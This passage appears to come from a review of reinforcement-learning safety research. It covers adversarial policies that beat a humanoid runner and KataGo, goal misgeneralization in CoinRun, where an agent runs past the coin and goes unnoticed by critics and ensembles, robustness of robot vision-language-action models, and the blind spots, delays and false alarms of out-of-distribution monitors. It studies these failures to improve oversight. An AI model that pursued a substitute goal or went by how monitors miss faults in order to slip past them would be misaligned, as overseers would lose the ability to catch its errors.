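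These results are therefore better evidence about deliberate attacks than about ordinary surprises, because the attackers trained for millions of steps against a frozen copy of their opponent's policy, and a pedestrian who behaves oddly has not trained against the car's. The experiments do show that an agent that beats its normal opponents can still have failures that a search can find. Retraining the runner reduced the first attacker's win rate to about 10%, but the researchers then trained another attacker that beat the new runner by tripping it. All of these games took place in simulation.

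### When nothing warns the operator

A failure is harder to stop if the agent's outputs look normal until it happens. In the test at 20 metres per second in Hoel and colleagues' intersection study, the agent's Q-values implied that it would cross before the other vehicle arrived, and it gave the same command to take the way as in successful crossings. As in the stopped-car test, the only warning was the disagreement between the ensemble's networks, which rose above the threshold as the vehicle neared the crossing. The study had no human operator, so it does not measure how often a person would have noticed the speeding vehicle and intervened.

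The drone's tracking error was close to that of the PID controller, so a log of that error would have shown no problem. But its electrical current was nearly three times as high, which an engineer could have detected with an ammeter. This kind of check works only if someone knows in advance which quantity to measure. Motor measurements would not reveal, for example, that a vehicle had pulled out smoothly into a gap that was too short.

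### Heaven or Hell

A silent mistake does less damage if the agent or an operator can correct it afterwards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a thought experiment called "Heaven or Hell" to examine mistakes that nobody can correct. An agent has two possible actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

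No learning method can guarantee a good result here. Suppose two worlds differ only in which of two actions leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. The agent has the same experience in both before it chooses, so it takes the first action with the same probability p in both. It therefore ends up in Hell with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, and at least one of these is 50% or more. Trying an action would reveal where it leads, but the agent could not then go back and choose the other.

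Training in a simulator removes this difficulty. In the intersection study, the agent lost one point for a collision and the episode ended. The next episode began with an undamaged vehicle, so the agent could crash as often as it needed to while it learned. With a real vehicle, as Plaut and colleagues put it, driving superbly later cannot make up for a crash.

They also point out that most mathematical guarantees for learning agents assume that every error is recoverable. Some assume that the agent regularly returns to its starting state, and others that it can get from any state to any other. Others make the assumption less obviously, by comparing the agent only with what a better policy would do from the states the agent has reached. By that standard, an agent permanently trapped where every action is equally bad is performing perfectly.

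Most real agents know more than the one in the thought experiment. An agent that has learned to avoid slow cars may also avoid a stopped one, and designers know many dangers in advance. Plaut and colleagues rely on such knowledge in their own work, which lets an agent apply what it has learned to similar states and ask a mentor about the rest. "Heaven or Hell" supports the narrower conclusion that a better learning algorithm will not make a choice safe when an action could be irreversible and nothing the agent knows helps predict where it leads.

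### Small risks over many steps

A small chance of an irreversible error becomes large if the agent takes it often enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as the product of the chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step therefore has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. The intersection agent makes four decisions per second, so it takes 1,000 steps in just over four minutes. For a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in that time, it would need to be about 99.999% safe at each step.

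Each step's chance of being safe is conditional on there being no catastrophe so far, so the calculation does not assume that the steps are independent. The 99.9% figure is only an illustration, and a constant risk is unrealistic because most steps on an open road are almost harmless. But concentrating the risk in a few steps does not necessarily help. If 990 steps carry no risk and the other ten are each 90% safe, the average is still 99.9%, and the chance of getting through all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

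Averaging over steps can hide this danger. An agent that crashes on the last of 1,000 steps has acted safely on 99.9% of them. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so a single step with no chance of avoiding it makes the whole product zero, however well the agent did on the others.

### Tasks with and without a point of no return

Many control errors are easy to recover from. If a thermostat overheats a room, the room can cool down, and a robot arm that drops a sturdy box can pick it up. In Ross and colleagues' terms, u is small in such tasks, and a wrong action wastes a little time or energy. The multiplication of risks does not apply to these errors, so the argument against letting an agent act alone is weak here.

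In other tasks, failure becomes unavoidable at some point, usually before any damage occurs. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, describes "irrecoverable" states, which are still safe but lead to failure whatever the controller does next. In Kang's example, a drone flies straight towards a tree because there is no obstacle within its next step. By the time the tree is one step away, the drone can no longer turn sharply enough to miss it.

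Even from a familiar state, every action available to an agent may eventually lead outside its training data. Kang's method therefore allows only actions after which the agent can remain in states like those in the data. In tests, a simulated hopping robot fell over when this restriction was too loose and stood still when it was too strict.

Whether an agent can recover from an error depends on its current state as well as its task. The truck that needed 78 metres to stop from highway speed would need about 1 metre at 3 metres per second. Holding its speed for one second too long could cause a fatal crash on a highway but make no difference in an empty car park. To tell whether the fourth premise applies, a developer therefore has to examine the states the machine can reach, because the task of driving includes both cases.

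Irreversible damage can also build up from individually harmless commands. For example, a long series of oscillations may overheat a drone's motor, even though no single oscillation would burn it out. A safety check that evaluates only the danger of the next command would allow every command in the series.

Real crashes are obviously irreversible, but the simulated collisions do not show how often trained agents pass a point of no return in real use, partly because the other cars took no action to avoid the truck.

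If a crash or other failure becomes unavoidable after a certain point, a warning must come before that point to be useful. In the stopped-car test, the truck detected the car just under five seconds before the last moment when hard braking could prevent a crash.

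## Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal, and the limits of wider training

Hoel and colleagues' truck hit the stopped car because their simulator gave every other vehicle a desired speed of at least 15 metres per second. If the range had started at zero, the agent would have met stopped cars throughout its training and would probably have learned to brake for them. Wider training would probably also have helped the intersection agent, which never saw a car faster than 12 metres per second, and the robot arm, which had only lifted light boxes. If developers make training varied enough, an agent will rarely meet anything unfamiliar, and a way of answering "I don't know" may not be worth adding.

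### Varying the simulator

Domain randomization means varying a simulator's physics and appearance during training. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values for properties such as mass, friction, lighting and camera position. The agent cannot rely on any one value, so it has to learn a policy that works across the range. Developers hope the real world will then resemble one more draw from that range.

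Procedural generation does the same for the layout of a task. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, the platform game in which Sedlmeier and colleagues later tested policy entropy. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, so developers can produce as many levels as they like. With enough levels and training time, the paper's algorithms learned a near-optimal policy for all CoinRun levels, including ones they had not trained on.

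Recent work on robots best supports the objection. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, studied vision-language-action models, or VLAs, the type of robot policy that Jang and colleagues tested with empty instructions. They took OpenVLA, an open model that had already learned from recorded demonstrations, and trained it further to put objects on a plate in simulation. Each training episode used one of 16 objects, one of 16 table surfaces and random positions for the object and the plate.

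One version learned by imitating 16,000 demonstrations, and more data did not improve its performance. The other imitated 140 demonstrations and then trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Test condition | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 78.1 | 93.8 |
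| New table surface | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Strong texture over the objects and arm | 55.7 | 63.0 |
| New object | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| New positions of object and plate | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6 | 74.5 |

The arm began every training episode in the same pose, yet the version trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 79.7% of tests with new starting poses. Its own mistakes during training had probably prepared it for them. Liu and colleagues found that its movements in training covered a wider area and more gripper angles than the demonstrations did. They also found that it learned to try again after a failed grasp, whereas the imitation version carried on as if the grasp had worked.

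Practice helped much less with changes in appearance. Under the strong texture, the reinforcement learning version lost 33% of its original success rate and the imitation version lost 29%. Liu and colleagues suspect that neither kind of training makes the arm robust to visual changes beyond the variety of tables the designers supplied. The arm can reach new poses by accident, but its actions don't change how the table looks.

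*Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) reports that other studies reached similar conclusions, with gains mainly in understanding instructions and carrying out movements. The experiment by Liu and colleagues covers only one simple task in simulation, and its demonstrations came from planning software, so they may be less varied than demonstrations by people. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can prepare an agent for some situations nobody planned.

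### The coin at the end of the level

A training set can vary in many respects but not in the one that matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels of the game CoinRun for 200 million steps. The terrain and enemies differed from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin.

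The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent dodged enemies and crossed obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible, as when a humanoid runner fell over when its opponent lay down.

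The cause is again the second premise. In every training level, "reach the coin" and "go right" required the same moves and earned the same reward, so 100,000 levels contained no evidence favoring either goal. The network learned whichever goal was easier. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to settle on a substitute goal when it depends on simpler features than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback.

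To test exactly what the agent had learned, they also used levels with an end wall that it could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The agent's critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, had instead learned to assign the highest values near the end wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to those values.

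### Why nobody notices

The coin, the ground and the enemies had all appeared many times in training, and only the coin's position was new. A monitor that compared images with the training data would detect the change only if it were sensitive to that position. The critic's estimates would not help, because they were high at the end of the level with or without the coin.

Disagreement between networks, which warned the truck, might also fail here. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents trained from several different random starting points. If every network in an ensemble had learned to go right, the networks would agree on that action. Langosco and colleagues did not measure such disagreement, so this is only a likely consequence of their results.

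Success rates can also hide the problem by making an agent seem to partly understand the goal. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that the trained agent did not seek out the moved coin, yet it collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because a character crossing the level often runs into the coin by accident. The replication suggests that the trained agent's higher rate may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

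Langosco and colleagues give a formal version of the distinction between lost skill and a wrong goal. Let τ be the path that an agent takes. They compare two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand (η), and is large if some goal would explain the path well. The second runs over "devices" d, which are simple rules that react to the current input without pursuing a goal. If the first sum gives the larger probability and the reward is low, the agent has pursued a wrong goal.

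They tested this on paths they had built by hand in a 20 by 20 grid. The calculation gave a path to the goal's former position a probability of 0.9999 of coming from a goal-directed agent, and gave the same probability to a path to the goal's actual position. A randomly wandering path received 0.0674. The calculation can therefore detect purposeful movement, but identifying the purpose as wrong requires the reward. Likewise, an operator watching the game will notice the error only if they know that the agent was supposed to get the coin.

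### How much variety is enough

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent missed far fewer moved coins, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

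In another game, the same remedy required much more variety. A mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then retrained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The mouse improved as the region grew, but it still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably in the corner.

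These results support the objection, provided that the developers know which feature to vary. In CoinRun they knew, because they had fixed the coin's position themselves. In a third game, Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. Before opening the last chests in the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Every object was familiar and only the ratio of keys to chests had changed, which a developer could easily overlook.

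Sometimes the training data do not even define the right answer. One agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Setting aside cases where the red line blocked the way, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is an error depends on whether the designers meant "yellow things" or "lines", and nothing in the agent's training could have told it which. (Researchers have also used such games to train agents that ask a mentor.)

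### Go programs and unusual opponents

KataGo learns Go by reinforcement learning from games against itself, and few agents have practised as much. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit it, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The opponent loses to amateurs, but human experts can copy its strategy and consistently beat several superhuman programs.

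When KataGo played without search, an earlier opponent won 99.9% of their games by inducing it to pass too soon. A pass is the no-op of Go, and here it made KataGo lose.

Later attempts at defence had only partial success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the known attack to its training. The program stopped losing to the original opponent. A newly trained opponent then won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version, and another won 56% against the May 2024 version even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
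- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The final program usually beat the attackers it had met. A new attacker won 81% of games against it, after using less than 5% as much computing power in training.
- They also trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, and the same kind of attack beat it too.

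Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. Tseng and colleagues write that the changes are subtle to people and have little effect on how hard the attack is to stop, but programs that had learned to stop one version did not reliably stop the next.

As with the humanoid games, these win rates show how agents fare against deliberate attacks, not ordinary surprises. Still, they are a strong reason to doubt that an agent has learned a general lesson just because it now handles the examples added to its training.

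### Robot models on slightly altered tasks

Recent benchmarks test robot models with changes that require no opponent, starting from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Several models score between 97% and 99% on LIBERO, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). But its test tasks are the same as its training tasks apart from tiny shifts in where the objects start. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) reached 91.7% without training a policy. Their program looked up similar moments in the demonstrations and reused the recorded movements.

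*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on tasks with changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings. All three models had learned by imitation and scored above 90% on the original tasks. When the researchers moved the objects in one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts and the other two in none. The arms often reached for where the object had been in training. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still went to the bottle's usual place and closed on nothing.

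This resembles the CoinRun agent running past the coin. An imitation learner has no reward, but in the demonstrations, moving towards an object looked the same as moving towards its usual location. Instructions raised the same problem. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that was told to pick up the butter in a scene where the training instruction had always named the alphabet soup. It picked up the soup. Across such tests, success fell almost to zero.

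*LIBERO-Plus* contains 10,030 altered tasks of seven kinds, including new camera positions, new starting poses for the arm and blurred images. To test wider training directly, Fei and colleagues started with a version of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, trained on all the LIBERO tasks together. They trained it further on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording, image noise and extra objects. The first two columns below compare OpenVLA-OFT as its developers usually train it, by imitation, with RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning. The last two compare the version trained on all the tasks before and after its further training. Each number is the percentage of tasks completed.

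| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | All-task version | With wider data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 56.4 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9 | 31.2 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 74.2 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| Image noise | 75.8 | 73.5 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| All seven kinds | 69.6 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 79.5 |

The wider data varied camera position and image noise. The score for camera position rose by 37.2 points, and the score for image noise rose by 10.7 points, enough to halve the failures under noise. The score for the arm's starting pose, which the data did not vary, rose by 8.6 points but was still only 30.3%. The camera gain may overstate how far the model generalises, because the new training angles were only five degrees from the test angles.

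The data probably contained no new starting poses because the researchers made it by replaying the original recorded movements in scenes with a new appearance and keeping the attempts that succeeded. A recorded movement still works if the wall changes colour, but it usually fails if the arm starts somewhere else. The researchers also left out demonstrations with moved target objects because they could not generate them reliably enough automatically. It was therefore easiest to add variations that did not change the correct movement.

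Reinforcement learning made almost no difference to RIPT-VLA's scores, although it had helped greatly in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, perhaps because there was little left to learn from RIPT-VLA's original tasks. RIPT-VLA's training makes several attempts from the same starting point and discards the group if all of them succeed or all fail. If each attempt has a 97% chance of success, it discards 78% of groups of eight. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the arm began with weak skills and the objects' positions varied widely, so it made many more mistakes to learn from.

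Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each pair, and it consistently succeeded less often than it would have if the effects of the two changes were independent. Suppose a model completes every normal task, 60% with a new camera position and 40% with image noise. If the effects were independent, it would complete 24% with both. Developers therefore cannot assume that training a model on each kind of change separately will prepare it for combinations.

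Newer models do far better on these tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on *LIBERO-Plus* overall and 96.2% with new starting poses. The best model Fei and colleagues tested scored 46.2% on those poses. *ΔWAM* also reports about 86% overall for π0.5. Both newer models learned from demonstrations, so imitation itself does not explain the low scores of 2025. The paper says its method does not solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of the scene. Researchers also keep adding tests, including two from this year, LIBERO-X and LIBERO-Para, cited in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026).

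### Fewer unfamiliar situations, but still an action in each

Wider training makes unfamiliar situations less frequent and often improves the agent's guess in those that remain. If it reduced them from one step in 1,000 to one in 100,000, an agent that makes four decisions a second would meet one about every seven hours on average instead of every four minutes. That may well be rare enough for a robot that sorts sturdy boxes.

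The training in these experiments added examples of how to act without showing the agent when not to, so it still had no alternative to acting in the cases it had not learned to handle. The 20,000 extra demonstrations for *LIBERO-Plus* were all successful attempts, and the researchers had removed the steps in which the arm did nothing. Liu and colleagues also removed very small movements, about a third of the total, from their demonstrations because the imitation model otherwise tended to get stuck. Their reward function gave the arm no credit for stopping when it was uncertain what to do.

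Rare failures are also harder to measure. To be 95% confident that unfamiliar situations occur less than once in 100,000 steps, a developer would need about 300,000 independent test steps without one. Those steps would have to come from the conditions in which the agent will work, not from its simulator.

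## Detecting an unfamiliar situation in time

A monitor is a separate program that runs beside the policy and warns when a situation is unfamiliar, which the policy's own outputs don't do. It reads the same observations as the policy, and often the chosen actions, and scores how much they differ from those in training. When the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm so that a person or another controller can take over. Developers can add a monitor to an agent they have already trained, whereas an ensemble of Q-networks has to learn the task itself.

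### What monitors measure

The simplest monitor stores states from training and measures the distance from the current state to the nearest stored one. This works well when a single reading is extreme, such as the position of a box at the edge of a table, but less well when a state contains many numbers. In the input of Hoel and colleagues' truck agent, the stopped car's relative speed differed by 0.75 from that of the slowest car in training. But if each of the 103 numbers in an ordinary state differs by 0.1 from the nearest stored state, the Euclidean distance is 1.01, so the ordinary state can appear less familiar than the one with the stopped car.

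*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight kinds of monitor, including two refinements of this idea. One of them, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a state is from the training average, after allowing for how the readings usually vary together. Suppose a robot's two wheels nearly always turn at the same speed. Speeds of 2 and 4 are then very unusual as a pair, even if each is common by itself. The method assumes that the training states form a single oval cloud. If a robot always passed a pillar on the left or the right, its average position would be inside the pillar, and that position would have the lowest Mahalanobis distance and so be rated the most familiar.

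A density estimate avoids this mistake. It places a small bump on every stored state and adds the bumps together, so the total is low inside the pillar, where the robot has never been. But the estimate becomes less reliable as the number of readings in each state grows.

Distance and density monitors both miss changes that leave each state looking ordinary. The heavy box is one example, and another is a delayed sensor, which reports a normal position that the machine was in a moment ago.

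Another monitor, the autoencoder, is a network that compresses a state into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it from them. Developers train it only on normal states, so a large rebuilding error suggests an abnormal one. If two readings were always equal in training, the network could store their average and output it twice. It would rebuild (3, 3) perfectly and turn (2, 4) into (3, 3), which is a clear error. But it would also rebuild (50, 50) perfectly, even if no reading in training exceeded 5.

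A monitor can detect a change in how the world responds by learning to predict the next state from the current state and action. If the model predicts that a box will rise by three centimetres and it rises by one, the two-centimetre gap is evidence that something has changed. A widely used version is PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model). It trains several networks that each predict a range of next states, draws samples from those ranges, and uses the smallest gap between any sample and the actual next state as its score. If a ball is equally likely to go left or right, some samples fall on each side, so neither outcome causes an alarm.

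Such a model can miss the truck in the empty car park, because the usual physics still applies there. It can also compare its prediction with the result of an action only after the agent has acted, so its evidence always comes at least one step late.

Other monitors summarise the last few observations. For each reading, *DEEDEE*, from October 2025, computes only the average over the last ten steps and how closely the latest value matches the earlier ones. A collection of random decision trees then scores how unusual these two numbers are. Training DEEDEE took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER, an earlier monitor that computes 794 features for each reading.

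The saving comes with weaker detection of some kinds of fault. For four of five severe faults in a simulated arm's actions or physics, *DEEDEE* had an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.72, while PEDM had one of 0.95 to 0.99. This makes sense because *DEEDEE* does not use the action and so cannot check whether the arm moved as commanded. When the researchers instead gave the arm's sensors noise that carried over from step to step, *DEEDEE* scored 0.77 to 0.87 and PEDM scored 0.50 to 0.87.

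### A robot arm that drops boxes

To find out whether monitors would prevent harm, Haider and colleagues tested three of them on their simulated box-carrying arm. The arm had trained for three million steps and received 25 numbers describing the gripper, the box and the target. The researchers froze the policy and recorded 100 normal episodes, which they used to fit the monitors:

- a distance monitor, which compared each state with the stored ones
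- a sequence monitor, which predicted the next few states from earlier ones without using the action
- PEDM, which predicted the next state from the current state and action.

They then ran 100 episodes with each of five changes: the larger box, the heavier box, the sphere, a normal box that started near the edges of the table, and a normal box that slid at 0.25 metres per second. They called an episode critical if the box fell more than ten centimetres, onto the table or the floor. Under normal conditions, the arm succeeded 99 times and had no critical drops.

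The researchers first scored the monitors in the usual way. They labelled every step of a normal episode as familiar and every step of a changed episode as unfamiliar, then calculated the AUROC. The averages were 0.90 for the distance monitor, 0.89 for the sequence monitor and 0.90 for PEDM, so the three seemed to perform about equally well.

These labels don't distinguish useful alarms from useless ones. Steps after a drop count as much as steps before it, even though the box's unusual position may be obvious after the drop. The labels also penalize a monitor for giving normal scores before the gripper touches the heavy box, when none of the 25 numbers differs from normal. This may be one reason why the AUROC for the heavy box was only 0.76 to 0.78.

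Haider and colleagues therefore measured how early an alarm would have to come. They replayed each critical episode from the same starting conditions, but commanded the arm to stop one step before the drop. If the box still fell, they tried again from two steps before, and kept going back until stopping the arm prevented the drop or they reached the start of the episode. On average, the arm had to stop between 10 and 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change.

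An alarm counted as a success only if it came early enough for stopping to work. The last three columns below give the number of successful alarms, converted from the paper's percentages. Each row covers 100 episodes.

| Change | Successes | Critical drops | Preventable by stopping | Distance | Sequence | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 14 | 52 | 51 | 43 | 49 | 51 |
| Heavier box | 82 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
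| Sphere | 56 | 36 | 32 | 21 | 25 | 29 |
| Box near table edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 12 | 22 | 20 |

Averaged over the five changes, the distance monitor gave a timely alarm for 52% of critical drops, the sequence monitor for 55% and PEDM for 65%. With the sphere, the distance monitor and PEDM had almost equal AUROCs, at 0.97 and 0.98, but PEDM gave a timely alarm for eight more drops. The distance monitor's alarm often came only after the sphere had fallen.

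Even a perfect monitor could not have prevented every drop by stopping the arm. With the moving box, 41 of the 68 drops happened no matter how early the arm stopped, probably because the box kept sliding without it. A different fallback might have prevented those drops. Across all five changes, stopping could have prevented 151 of the 198 critical drops, and PEDM gave a timely alarm for 122 of those 151 (81%).

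### False alarms in the box study

The false-alarm rates were 85% for the distance monitor, 84% for the sequence monitor and 81% for PEDM. The paper defines these rates only briefly, but they match the share of changed episodes in which a monitor raised an alarm and no critical drop occurred. With the heavy box, for example, 70 episodes had no critical drop, and the published rates correspond to alarms in 28, 38 and 39 of them. The rates therefore do not mean that the monitors raised alarms in most normal episodes.

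Counting all of these alarms as false is too strict. With the larger box, 48 episodes had no critical drop, but the arm still failed to deliver the box in at least 34 of them. A warning that the policy could not handle the situation would have been correct in those episodes.

The criticism is fair when the box is near the table edge. This situation was new to the arm but mostly harmless, with 89 successes in 100 episodes. The distance monitor gave a timely alarm for 11 of the 12 critical drops, the best result of the three monitors, but it also raised an alarm in 76 of the 88 episodes without a critical drop. Stopping the arm at every alarm would have halted at least 87 episodes to prevent 11 drops. The measured distance correctly showed that the box was in an unusual place, but not whether the policy could reach the box and carry it safely.

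The heavy box, by contrast, looked familiar but was dangerous. The arm delivered it in 82 episodes, and at least 12 of those included a critical drop. Stopping the arm an average of about 19 steps before the drop would have prevented all 30 drops, but the distance monitor gave a timely alarm for only three and PEDM for 13. The monitors had little time because the box's weight affects the 25 numbers only once the arm tries to move it. A force sensor in the wrist would reveal the weight as soon as the arm began to lift, but designers would fit one only if they had thought of weight as a possible problem.

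Lower thresholds would have triggered earlier alarms for the heavy box, but also even more unnecessary alarms near the table edge. Haider and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar situations is a sensitive but unspecific safety measure, because it does not show whether a situation is dangerous.

### Nine faults in a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues released *OOD-RL-Bench* in July 2026 to compare monitors on a wider range of faults. Their demonstration uses one trained agent that controls a simulated lunar lander. The agent receives eight numbers for the lander's position, motion, tilt and leg contacts, and it can fire one of three engines or none. They fitted eight monitors to 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps, then tested them on nine faults, with 20 flights per fault. Each fault began at step 166.

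To calculate the AUROC, the researchers took each score from after the start of the fault and compared it with the score at the same step of a normal flight from the same starting conditions. Matching the steps matters because a monitor's score can also rise during a normal flight, for instance as the lander nears the ground. One monitor, which measured how quickly similar flight paths drifted apart, had an AUROC of 0.90 when they compared scores from before and after the fault, but only 0.54, barely better than guessing, when they compared scores from the same step.

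For each fault, the table gives the highest AUROC and the average delay, in steps, before the monitor with that AUROC raised an alarm. The last column gives the shortest average delay of any monitor. A flight with no alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the time from the start of the fault to the end of the flight.

| Fault | Best AUROC | Delay of that monitor | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
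| Random sensor noise | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Readings shuffled over time | 0.999 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Readings dropping to zero | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.997 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Movements larger than normal | 0.927 | 297 | 27 |
| Engine command stuck | 0.919 | 45 | 32 |
| Movements growing gradually larger | 0.869 | 326 | 81 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 323 | 73 |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 | 146 |

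Sensor faults were mostly easy to detect, and a monitor that summarised recent readings did best on three of them. The density estimate did best on the sudden shift and the stuck engine. PEDM had the highest AUROC for the other four faults, as expected when readings no longer fit the preceding state and action. But PEDM raised no alarms in the 20 flights with the fault tied to the main engine.

Larger faults were also much easier to detect. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when the researchers made each movement 1.15 times its normal size, and 0.927 when they made it 2.2 times its normal size. A monitor that measures the right thing can therefore still score low, because the change may be too small to stand out from ordinary prediction errors.

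The sensor faults were easy to detect, but this result may not carry over to a real flight. The researchers added all the sensor faults to recordings of finished flights, so the agent never acted on a false reading. In a real lander, a false reading could lead to a wrong command and change the lander's later states. That might make the fault easier to detect but would leave less time to respond. The researchers present the results as a demonstration of their benchmark, not a final ranking of monitors.

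### Why the best-ranked monitor was the slowest

PEDM had the highest average AUROC across the nine faults (0.874) but also the longest average delay (272 of the 334 steps). The monitor that summarised recent readings had an average AUROC of 0.839 and a delay of 49 steps.

A monitor can have an almost perfect AUROC and still miss a fault, because AUROC only compares abnormal scores with normal ones, while an alarm requires a score above a fixed threshold. Suppose a monitor's normal scores are nearly always between 1 and 2, but one bumpy landing produced a 10. During a fault, its scores are between 4 and 6. Its AUROC is almost perfect because these scores are higher than nearly all the normal ones, but if the threshold is 10, the monitor never raises an alarm.

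Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold this way in the benchmark, using the highest score from a separate set of normal flights. For most of the other monitors, they used a high percentile. During a fault, PEDM's scores were often higher than the matching normal scores but stayed below the threshold until late in the flight.

A short delay can be misleading too. An alarm that went off at random on 1% of steps would have an average delay of about 96 steps over a span of 334, which is shorter than PEDM's. For two of the faults, the fastest monitors also raised alarms sooner than PEDM, but their scores were hardly related to the fault. For the delayed readings, the fastest monitor took 73 steps and had an AUROC of 0.533. For the fault tied to the main engine, the fastest took 146 steps and had an AUROC of 0.470, slightly worse than guessing.

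### A later test with lower thresholds

In their study of irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues tested fifteen monitors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. They proposed a new monitor that uses two networks. One predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a. The other works backwards and predicts s from s′ and a. The monitor compares how likely the observed transition is under each:

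i = log q_forward(s′ | s, a) − log q_backward(s | s′, a)

It then measures how far i is from its normal average μ(t) at that step of an episode, in units of its normal standard deviation σ(t):

z = |i − μ(t)| / σ(t)

If i normally averages 2 at step 300, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 4 gives a z of 4. The monitor averages z over the last 20 steps. The researchers hoped that the comparison would cancel out transitions that are hard to predict in both directions and leave the abnormal ones.

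The new monitor had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. Removing only the backward network did not significantly change the AUROC, and alarms came about two steps sooner, so the researchers recommend the version without it. The improvement came mostly from averaging over recent steps, with smaller contributions from including the action and allowing for normal changes during an episode.

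In this study, the average delay was 11.1 steps for the new monitor and 12.5 for PEDM, which had averaged 272 in the lander benchmark. The researchers set every threshold but one at the 95th percentile of normal scores, so the monitors raised alarms on about 5% of normal steps. The lower threshold probably explains much of PEDM's shorter delay, but the faults were also easier to detect. The averages covered only four faults, three in the sensors and one in the motors, and left out the kinds PEDM had been slowest to catch.

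Chance accounts for part of the speed at this threshold too. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would take 19 steps on average. A real monitor with no useful information would probably take longer, because false alarms tend to occur in clusters. Even so, a delay of 12 steps is less impressive than it looks.

The hardest faults in the lander benchmark remained difficult to detect. In the two environments that allowed tests of delayed readings, the new monitor's AUROC was about 0.68. When a fault affected only one action in a simulated two-link pendulum, no monitor scored above 0.65.

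### Six false alarms a minute

Haider and colleagues set their thresholds so that about 1% of normal steps would cause a false alarm, a common choice in machine learning research. At a 1% rate, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would raise six false alarms a minute, or 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. At the 5% rate of the irreversibility study, it would raise 30 a minute.

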